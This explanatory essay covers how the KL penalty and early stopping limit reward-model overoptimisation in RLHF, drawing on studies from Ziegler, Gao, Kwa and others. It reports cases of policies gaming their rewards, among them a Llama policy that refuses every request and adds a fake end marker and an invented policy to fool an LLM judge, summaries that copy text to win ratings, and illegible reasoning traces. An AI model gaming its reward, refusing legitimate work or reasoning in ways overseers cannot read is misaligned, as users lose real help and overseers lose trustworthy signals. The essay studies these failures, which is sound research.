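The policy could reach gibberish unusually easily in this experiment. With only 24 tokens, a gap of 9 nats a token adds up to 216 nats, compared with 1,800 for 200 tokens. The classifier had learned to sort reviews and never had to judge whether text made sense. Even in the experiments with human ratings, Ziegler's team asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty for coherence. A modern reward model learns from comparisons of whole replies and usually scores random tokens low, so removing the penalty should do less damage.

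In those experiments with human ratings, the team adjusted λ during training to hold the divergence at 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment, because runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. A published value of λ is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy moved.

### The sign-flip bug

While reorganising their code for the same project, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people rated lowest. They had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing innocent passages. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

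Ziegler and colleagues would normally expect a reversed reward to lead to incoherent output. In this case, they report, the KL penalty's sign had changed too, and training still pulled the policy towards natural language. But a penalty with the wrong sign would reward the policy for moving away from natural language. Their account makes sense if the code subtracted the penalty from the reward before the flip. Reversing the total would then reverse both parts, and flipping the penalty a second time would restore it. They don't set out these steps, so this is only a likely reading.

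The bug shows that a policy can move far towards terrible content and remain fluent, which is what the formula predicts if the penalty was still working. It is weaker evidence than the run without a penalty because the team had no matching run that reversed only the reward. People were also rating fresh samples throughout, so the penalty wasn't the only safeguard.

### Weakening the penalty

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They ran PPO against an early version of their reward model, using a range of values of λ, the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

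A small amount of optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. The main runs used λ = 0.05 and a later reward model, and labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones.

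Stiennon and colleagues printed samples from one of the badly over-optimised policies, which they call the "KL 250" model. If that figure is in nats, it comes to more than 5 nats per token for a 48-token summary, about half the figure for gibberish in the example above. Nearly all the samples follow one template, including the summaries of a post about learning gymnastics and a post about a broken fridge. Somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, three question marks follow, the situation is "negatively effecting" some part of life "thoght wise", and the summary ends with a plea for help.

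These summaries are degenerate, since any reader can see that they are broken. But each one still describes its post, and none is a string of random tokens. This suggests that a policy with a weak penalty gets worse gradually, by exaggerating features of text it can already write. It also shows that a policy can have a large KL divergence without writing nonsense, so the divergence is only a rough guide to readability.

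*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of stabilising PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. With plain PPO, the reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 saw a matching improvement. The replies became longer, and the policy became more certain of its wording and settled into fixed patterns. Limiting the size of the rewards helped for a while, but the same trends continued, and the researchers expected a similar collapse in longer runs. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept long training runs stable. The researchers recommended the KL penalty, at λ = 0.05, because the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings and had no clear advantage.

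Zheng and colleagues point out that Anthropic earlier used a much smaller λ of 0.001 and found that the penalty had no significant effect on training. Both results could be right, since the λ values nominally differed by a factor of 50 and the rewards may have been on different scales. But if the penalty did almost nothing in Anthropic's runs, other safeguards presumably kept its models' text readable.

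The collapse that Zheng and colleagues describe may not involve gibberish, since long, formulaic replies can be fluent. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that the KL penalty limits overoptimisation than that it prevents degenerate text. A test more relevant to readability started PPO from a pretrained model that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning. The model's language deteriorated severely even though the training recipe included a KL penalty, so in that run the penalty did not make up for the poor starting point.

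*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that tuning λ raised the gold reward that PPO could reach. This shows that the penalty affects quality, but not whether any setting produced unreadable text. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early, so a shorter run might have had the same effect.

### When the reward model's errors are extreme

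The penalty discourages gibberish by outweighing any extra reward it receives, so it could fail if a reward model gave some replies enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues worked out when this would happen. They treated the reward as the sum of a reply's true quality and an error, and looked at how rewards are distributed across the reference policy's replies.

The KL penalty's effectiveness depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the reference policy. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the chance of a reward above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that target on average while keeping its KL divergence from the reference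 policy within the limit.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² under the reference policy, so that one reply in 10^12 scores above a million. A policy that copies the reference policy but raises this chance to one in 100,000 increases its average reward by about 20 points, because rewards above a million average two million in this distribution. The divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, because such replies are still very rare even though they are ten million times more common. Earning a reward above a billion once in 100 million replies would give the same 20 points with even less divergence.

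A policy can't get a high average reward with little KL divergence if the reference probability of a reward above t is e^(−t). Scores above a million then have a reference probability of e^(−1,000,000), and making them as common as one in 100,000 requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Aiming for higher rewards doesn't reduce the divergence needed for the same average gain. Kwa and colleagues proved that with light tails, a limit on the divergence also limits how much average reward a policy can gain.

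They call the heavy-tailed case "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy in the example behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but occasionally gives a reply that earns an extremely high score, so it wouldn't constantly write gibberish. The case is catastrophic because reward has gone up while true quality has hardly changed.

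Light tails are more reassuring. If the error and the true quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality grows without limit as λ shrinks. Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models probably break the independence assumption. The models' errors may well be larger on strange text, which is usually bad. If so, a weak penalty could lead the policy towards gibberish even with light tails.

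### What real reward models look like

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling with 7 billion parameters and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by a Llama 2 chat model. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama text both roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

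Sampling can easily miss the most extreme scores, and their direct search helps find them. If a policy used the best string from that search 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama 2, its divergence would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The string would be worth using only if λ were below about 0.0014. They note that a policy could gain far more reward for the same divergence by favouring the better replies that Llama 2 already writes.

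TOMPA raises doubts about these measurements, but it doesn't show that reward models have heavy tails. A random sample would have missed the particular nonsense that TOMPA found, and Kwa's direct search, which covered only 133-token strings, could have missed exploits that work only in longer text.

However, whether the tails are heavy depends on how often the reference policy would write high-scoring replies. TOMPA's experiment doesn't measure that, because its policies sent raw token numbers straight to the reward model. A score of 33.64 also isn't large compared with the thousands of nats of KL divergence that long gibberish would normally add. The catastrophic case needs rewards that keep growing much faster than the replies become improbable, and TOMPA found no such rewards.

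Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works despite flawed reward models. The tails they measured were mostly light, so their theorem doesn't show that the penalty fails in current systems. But the guarantee for light tails depends on an assumption that is probably false, so the penalty's success in practice must also depend on other features of the training or the reward models.

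### Strange behaviour can be cheap

The penalty also relies on the reference policy giving bad behaviour a tiny probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this is unsafe to assume when the reference policy learned by imitating people. Developers may trust those people, but the reference policy only predicts what they would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible predictor has to give some probability to actions those people would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out.

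Suppose people never take a certain action, but the reference policy gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the reference policy has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from human behavior, because the formula divides by the human probability of the action, which is zero.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one could make the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then pursue reward regardless of the consequences. Until that event occurs, the two programs fit the data equally well, so the predictor has to keep giving some weight to the longer one.

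If the additional instructions take 100 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−100) of the weight of the original. A policy that follows the longer program therefore has a KL divergence of at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats. This limit applies to the total divergence, no matter how long the policy pursues reward. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

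The theorem applies to strange behaviour that a short rule can describe, such as repeating the same phrase forever. It therefore gives a theoretical reason to worry about token loops, which are already likely under real language models once they have started. The argument doesn't imply a small KL penalty for random gibberish, because a particular sequence of 200 random tokens takes many bits to describe, so the idealised predictor gives it a tiny probability.

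Cohen and colleagues tested whether the theory matters in practice using Mixtral 8x7B, a large open model. They found that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that a policy trained with a penalty for diverging from it exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that today's systems are too weak to show the theorised failure exactly. They propose using a reference policy that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet build a practical version to test.

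### The errors of human raters

Zack Davis, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, has argued for the KL penalty. John Wentworth, another writer there, replied that human ratings cannot reveal the raters' own errors. The formula for the best policy strongly supports the penalty, because the reward only has to adjust the probabilities of replies that a fluent model might already write. The reward model can therefore be badly wrong about random strings without doing harm.

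Wentworth's objection concerns a different kind of error. If people consistently prefer a reply that is actually worse, the reward model will learn the same preference, and people who rate the trained model will approve of the result. High ratings then can't show that the training worked. The KL penalty doesn't help if the reference policy is likely to write the reply people wrongly prefer. The objection matters a great deal for flattery and other plausible-looking exploits, but much less for gibberish, because raters can see that gibberish is broken.

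Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models to summarise. Labellers preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

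Ziegler's team applied the KL penalty throughout, with λ at 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news, but it did not prevent the model from copying, because copied sentences are fluent and the reference policy already copied some of the time. The ratings alone suggested that the model wrote better summaries than people did. The team discovered the copying by measuring how much of the model's text came straight from the source.

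## Short training runs

A policy can stay close to the reference policy without a KL penalty if developers stop training early. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy a little, so a run of a few hundred steps may end before the policy reaches outputs that the reward model badly overrates. The protection this gives depends on how quickly the policy moves away from the reference policy and how far it can move before quality falls.

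### How distance grows with training

KL divergence grows slowly at first. In the earlier example with two replies, training moved 20 percentage points of probability from one to the other and produced a divergence of 0.154 nats. Moving only 10 points would have produced 0.044 nats, less than a third as much. In general, doubling a small change roughly quadruples the divergence.

If every training step moved the policy by the same amount in the same direction, its KL divergence from the initial policy would grow with the square of the number of steps. Steps in random directions would partly cancel out, so the divergence would grow only in proportion to their number. Gao and colleagues found roughly quadratic growth when they trained without a KL penalty, which suggests that the steps mostly pushed the same way. With quadratic growth, a run on course for 40 nats would reach only about 10 by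 the halfway point.

A limit on the divergence also limits how often the policy can write a particular string, however highly the reward model scores it. If the policy writes a string a fraction p of the time, and the reference policy writes it with probability q, the divergence is at least

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The 200-token gibberish string in the previous section had a log-probability of −2,000 under the reference policy. A policy with a divergence of 10 nats could write it in at most about 0.5% of its replies. For the token loop, with a log-probability of −119, the limit is about 9%. There is no limit for junk that the reference policy already writes once in 9,200 replies, because writing it every time takes only 9.1 nats. Short runs therefore, like the KL penalty, protect only weakly against loops and common junk. The 0.5% limit applies to a single string, and the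 limit on all gibberish is looser because the many possible gibberish strings have a higher combined probability under the reference policy.

The number of steps is only a rough guide to the divergence. A higher learning rate moves the policy further at each step, and so does training several times on each batch of replies. Policy size can also matter. Gao and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter policy had diverged less than their 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps.

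### Where gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward with the curve R(d) = d (α − β ln d), which peaks at ln d = α/β − 1. The bracket equals β there, so the highest gold reward is β times the value of d at the peak.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, gold reward peaks at 1.36 when ln d = 1 (d ≈ 2.72), where the divergence is about 7.4 nats. It falls back to zero, its level before reinforcement learning, when ln d = α/β = 2, where the divergence is about 55 nats.

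For any α and β, the curve returns to zero at a d that is e, or about 2.7, times the d at the peak. If d grows in proportion to the number of steps, a policy that is at its best after 1,000 steps is no better than its starting point after about 2,700. It reaches 85% of the peak reward at 500 steps and has fallen to 61% by 2,000. Stopping at half the best number of steps therefore gives up less reward than stopping at twice that number, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is gives up little by ending the run early.

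The curve measures quality rather than readability, so a policy that has lost all its gains may still write as fluently as the model it started from.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty changes this curve. They trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, and varied λ between runs. Without a penalty, the divergence kept growing. With the larger penalties, it levelled off, and so did the gold reward. But when they plotted gold reward against divergence, the runs all followed the same curve. A penalised policy at 10 nats was no better than an unpenalised policy when it reached 10 nats. Gao and colleagues describe the penalty's effect on gold reward as "akin to early stopping".

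A simple calculation shows why a penalty might act this way. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d. Suppose it rises by one point for each unit of d. The penalty is λ times the divergence, or λd², so the reward minus the penalty, d − λd², is highest at d = 1/(2λ). Training then settles there however many more steps it runs. A λ of about 0.18 would hold the policy near the 7.4-nat peak in the example above, while a λ of 0.05 would let it reach 100 nats. Halving λ quadruples the divergence.

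With λ at 0.001, the penalty would stop the policy only when the KL divergence reached 250,000 nats, and a real run would end long before then. This may be why Anthropic found that a penalty of that size had no significant effect on training, although the calculation depends on the scale of the rewards.

At the same divergence, penalised policies earned more proxy reward than unpenalised ones. This fits the theory that the best policy under a penalty earns the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence. The extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward, so it came from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that this difference in proxy reward means the two methods produce different policies, even if their gold rewards match. Two policies with the same divergence and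 average quality could still exploit the reward model in different ways.

Gao and colleagues had some evidence that this result was particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, and they mostly used default ones. Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO's limit on each update made the divergence from the starting point grow much more slowly. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

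In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. trained policies of up to 6 billion parameters and used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They warn that reward models may share errors, so the gold model could miss some mistakes made by the proxy reward model used in training. They also expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and thought that their fitted curve relating gold reward to KL divergence might not hold for policies that could.

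### Evidence that distance is not everything

By contrast, Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. If he is right, early stopping can't fully replace the penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide some support for this. They trained Qwen models against learned reward models for 500 or 1,000 steps and used early stopping in every run. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared each policy's replies with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter policy won 52.8% of comparisons when trained with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one. The corresponding win rates were 27.6% and 21.7% at 1.5 billion parameters, and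 16.9% and 12.8% at 0.5 billion.

If the penalty acted only as early stopping, it shouldn't have helped here. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because the researchers searched for the best λ at each model size. This gave the penalised policies more chances to do well than the unpenalised ones, which had no λ to tune.

A second experiment by Ackermann and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They used reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. According to the formula for the best policy, two rounds with the same λ have the same optimum as one round with half that λ, so resets should do no more than a weaker penalty. But on a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts, resets reached a higher gold reward than any value of λ without resets. The policy won 78.1% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 62.2% for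 ordinary GRPO with a carefully tuned penalty. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to training settling where small changes to the network hardly alter the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of several strengths with a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of reply the reward model was trained on. Policies trained with the penalties overoptimised at divergences where those trained with the other method were still improving. This makes sense, because a reward model can stay accurate when the policy moves a long way towards kinds of reply it was trained on, but become inaccurate after a short move towards kinds it has never seen.

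Best-of-n sampling shows the same problem with using distance as a universal measure. It leaves the policy unchanged, draws n replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or overoptimisation. They conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different methods.

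### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the sampling. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward as λ ln(π/π0) plus a constant. DPO adjusts the policy until this implied reward fits the human comparisons, so developers can train on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on Reddit summaries. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of λ, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Policies with weak penalties did best after only about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their divergence kept rising, so even a single pass can be too long.

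The curve that Gao and colleagues proposed fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence itself. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as theirs, so the results support the finding that win rates rise and then fall, but don't single out one formula. λ alone didn't determine how far a model diverged. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model diverged much further than the larger ones and began to overoptimise almost immediately.

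Rafailov and colleagues explain how DPO could lead to strange text even though it has no reward model to exploit. Suppose there are three possible replies, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison favouring A over B and one favouring B over A. The training objective depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely therefore fits the data, even one that gives almost all its probability to C, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial problem, all three methods they tested moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. The experiments with real language models measured win rates, so they don't show whether over-trained summarisers produced gibberish.

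### A case where no penalty worked

In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on arithmetic puzzles that require combining three or four numbers to reach a target. Because a program can check the answers, the researchers could compare a learned reward model with a perfect reward on the same task. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model solved 43.5% of new puzzles of familiar types.

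With the perfect reward, PPO kept improving the policy throughout the run. With the reward model, it helped for about 2,500 steps, after which accuracy fell below the starting level. Longer training therefore did harm only when the reward had errors that the policy could exploit.

These runs had no KL penalty, because the researchers found that a strong penalty stopped the policy from learning and a weak one let its accuracy drop. They gave a large negative reward to any reply containing a token outside the most likely choices that together held 95% of the reference policy's probability. This restriction rules out most random gibberish, but it only delayed the drop in accuracy. In a run with neither this restriction nor a KL penalty, accuracy quickly fell to zero.

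If a penalty were equivalent to early stopping, some value of λ should have held the policy near the point it reached at 2,500 steps. Zhang and colleagues don't report which values they tried, so they may have missed it. The policy's errors were also readable. For a target of 24, one wrong answer was "6*3=18, 7-3=4, 18+4=22", which is ordinary arithmetic that ends at the wrong number. The reward model gave it 3.28, more than twice the score of another wrong answer in the paper.

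### How short is short enough?

Some failures appear only after hundreds of training steps. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps without a KL penalty. The rewards came from small LLM judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that also served as the gold judge. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the highest possible training reward while their gold scores collapsed. Neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse, though larger judges delayed it.

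When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. The researchers read the replies and found that a Llama policy had learned to refuse almost any request. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a fake end-of-reply marker, a note praising the refusal and an invented policy justifying the refusal. All 100 replies the researchers inspected used this strategy.

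The reply was readable, but any user would see that it was useless, so it comes close to degenerate text. A run of 500 steps would probably have ended before the model found this strategy. Watching the gold score would not have given anyone a reason to stop training, because the gold judge also scored such replies highly.

Other failures appear much sooner. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with a weak LLM judge. Without any safeguard, the judge's score rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the policy filled its replies with brackets and made-up HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. Stopping at the early peak presumably would have too, but a developer who watched only the judge's score would have had no reason to stop then.

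Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for confidence in its own output, measured in four ways, with no outside check on whether its code worked. Within 100 steps, average reply length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and repetition rose from 0.1% to between 1.7% and 3.0%. In longer runs, three of the four measures instead led the model to fill nearly all of its 8,192-token limit with almost completely predictable text. The same model kept writing long, varied solutions when the reward came from running the code.

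Adding a KL penalty with λ at 0.005 had mixed results. For one confidence measure, accuracy was 13.0% at step 80 with the penalty and 9.3% at step 200 without it, so the penalty may only have slowed the decline. With the other three measures, the penalty stopped replies from running to the length limit, but they shrank to between about 1,000 and 1,200 tokens. Final accuracy rose slightly for two of these measures and fell for the third. Training three times on each batch sped up the decline for most measures, which again shows that the number of steps alone is a poor measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point.

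The table lists run lengths and KL coefficients from research experiments, none of which trained a released product.

| Study | Source of reward | Length of run | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reward model trained on human ratings | Two million replies | 0.03 for Reddit posts, 0.1 for news | Fluent summaries with much copying |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Reward model trained on simulated preferences | Half a pass through the data | Adjusted to hold the divergence at 0.15 | Mostly fluent but formulaic replies |
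| Lyu and colleagues | LLM judge | 300 steps | 0 | Five known junk replies in 76,800 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLM judges trained to imitate a larger one | Up to 1,200 steps | 0 in the main runs | Policies exploited the judges |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences | 500 or 1,000 steps | Tuned for each model size | Penalty raised win rates |
| Zhang and colleagues, on puzzles | Reward model trained on checked answers | 2.56 million replies | 0 in the main runs | Gains for 2,500 steps, then losses |
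| Jin and colleagues | The policy's own confidence | Mostly 70 to 200 steps | 0 or 0.005 | Replies shrank or ran to the limit |

Training steps aren't comparable across studies. Each step taken by Jin and colleagues used 1,024 replies, so their policies collapsed after about 100,000 replies. Ziegler's team used about twenty times as many without producing gibberish. The difference probably comes from the reward. A policy rewarded for confidence can increase it almost immediately by writing something short or predictable. Whether a run is short enough therefore depends on how quickly the policy can find a way to exploit the reward.

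### How the two controls differ

A KL penalty and a short run both limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy, and whichever takes effect first determines the distance. In the calculation above, a λ of 0.05 would let the policy settle at 100 nats. If the developer ended training at 10 nats, the penalty would be cancelling only about a third of the push from the reward, and the length of the run would be the main limit. With ten times as many steps, the penalty would become the main limit. Ziegler's team adjusted λ to hold the divergence near a target, which Kwa and colleagues say is common. This turns the penalty into a direct limit on distance.

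The evidence that short training runs and the KL penalty are interchangeable for gold reward comes mainly from one set of experiments, and the reference resets are a clear exception. The case for treating the two as one safeguard is stronger for readability, because the limit on how often a policy can write an improbable string depends only on the KL divergence, whichever control produced it.

A KL penalty still restrains the policy after ten times as many steps, while the protection from a short run disappears as soon as somebody extends it. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability. Without a penalty, how far the policy moves from the initial model depends on the number of steps, the size of each step and how consistently the reward pushes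 the policy in one direction.

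## Long training without a KL penalty

Ziegler's GPT-2 policy wrote gibberish after the team removed the KL penalty. Developers of many recent reasoning models have also removed the penalty, but those models still give readable answers. Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and developers train them largely with RLVR, often in long runs.

These models provide an imperfect natural experiment on the KL penalty, because RLVR also replaces the reward model with an answer checker, which rarely rewards gibberish. They can show whether long training without the penalty makes text unreadable, but they can't show directly what a policy would do if a reward model rewarded gibberish.

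### Who dropped the penalty, and why

Lambert writes in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to improve learning. He reports that the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes for Kimi K2 through Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. But Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi among the models that kept the penalty. They may mean an earlier version, or a penalty on distance from a recent copy of the policy rather than from the starting model.

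Lambert's team measured the trade-off while building TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set λ to zero. Instability grew once an agent took more than ten turns on a task, and the team saw none below five turns. Lambert blames a gap between the version of the policy that writes the replies and the version that training updates. The two run on different software and can diverge, a problem that a penalty on distance from the starting model doesn't target. Newer methods skip the update for any token on which the two versions differ too much, so these runs still have another kind of restraint.

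He also shows a GRPO run with no KL penalty (λ = 0) on the pretrained OLMo-2-7B, without supervised fine-tuning first. Over about a million problem attempts, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, which he calls a healthy shape. Zheng and colleagues also started from a pretrained model but used a learned reward model, and the language deteriorated severely despite a KL penalty. The comparison suggests that the source of the reward matters more than the penalty, although a healthy curve doesn't guarantee readable text.

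### Not every KL penalty works as intended

Comparisons between runs with and without a KL penalty depend on how developers calculate the KL divergence, which in practice they estimate from the tokens the policy samples. The simplest estimate, K1, is −ln r, where r is the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the current policy's. A common alternative, K3, is r − 1 − ln r. Both average out to the true divergence, but K3 usually varies less between samples.

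Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces directly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, showed that these choices change what the policy learns:

- K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average.
- K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise and no restraint.
- K3 in the reward adds an error that can push the policy away from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the current policy gives it 1%. Then r is 50, and K3 comes to about 45. Training punishes the policy heavily for choosing a token that the reference policy favours.
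- K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, acts like a penalty on the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, calculated token by token.

The swap in the last case matters for gibberish. In the earlier example, training raised gibberish from one in a million to 30%. If the gibberish is a single token, the ordinary divergence is about 3.5 nats, or about 5.6 if the token had started at one in a billion. The swapped divergence is about 0.36 nats in both cases, because it depends on how much probability the ordinary tokens lost, not on how improbable the gibberish token was before training. The formula for the best policy, which heavily penalizes very improbable text, therefore doesn't strictly apply to GRPO runs with the usual penalty.

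Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with λ from 0.05 to 1. With K3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every value. With K1 in the loss, both models became unstable at some values. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, and in both cases smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. At λ = 0.05, it raised Qwen's accuracy over K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics benchmarks and 19% on college science questions, in relative terms.

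They also tested asynchronous training, which saves time in large runs by using replies from out-of-date versions of the policy. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles was unstable without a KL penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss steadied it at a λ of only 0.005. Regularly resetting the reference policy can also close the gap.

A KL penalty can therefore help even when the reward is reliable, and a badly implemented one can cause the collapse it is meant to prevent. However, Shah and colleagues tracked accuracy rather than readability, and accuracy can collapse without the text becoming gibberish.

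### What happened to the language

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RLVR directly from a pretrained model. Its developers reported "poor readability and language mixing", particularly between English and Chinese (Sullivan and Koller, 2026, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*). Penalising the mixing made the text easier to read but hurt performance.

Mixing languages may have helped the model reason, or the extra penalty may have competed with accuracy during training. Discouraging mixing doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which uses GRPO without a KL penalty, cites an experiment in which rewarding a small model only for accuracy drove its language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency fixed this with no loss of accuracy. Sullivan and Koller also doubt that mixing always counts as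 a departure from human language, since bilingual people do it too.

Later models have produced stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The fragment contains stray quotation marks and the phrases "forging above" and "Ear illusions", then continues with "Now final code steps". OpenAI's earlier model o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", as quoted in the discussion under the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours*.

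Commenters on the post gave some rates, which suggest that these may be more than rare accidents that people noticed because they were odd. The word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's traces on hard science questions as in ordinary web text. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Many of the foreign words made sense in context, but they were more frequent when the model's reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops, which do count as degenerate text.

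Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 paper by Jose, who found nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid traces from leading reasoning models. Deleting those passages considerably lowered accuracy, which seemed to show that the models were using text people couldn't understand.

Some of this evidence has not held up. Jose tested DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, using a copy hosted by Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with a copy hosted by Novita. Both tests used the same 100 science questions with three replies to each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the traces were. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. About a fifth of Targon's traces scored 7 or more, while none of Novita's scored above 5. Novita's copy also answered more questions correctly, 40.5% against 36.6%, so Targon's copy was probably faulty.

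Jose replied that he found this convincing and that his paper didn't adequately support some of its claims. He still defended the evidence that models make some use of illegible text, and thought his results for Qwen models were probably less sensitive to the host, though he wasn't confident.

The deletion test has a separate weakness. A model that wasn't trained on edited traces could become less accurate when continuing from one, even if the deleted text was useless. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* raises this problem and suggests a better test, proposed by Fabien Roger. Developers would train one copy of a model on the original traces and another on the same traces without the gibberish, then compare their accuracy.

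Other odd traces look like human shorthand. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalised long traces and rewarded the use of a single language. On logic puzzles, the model dropped verbs and spaces as the trace went on, and it abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg", even though "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with full words.

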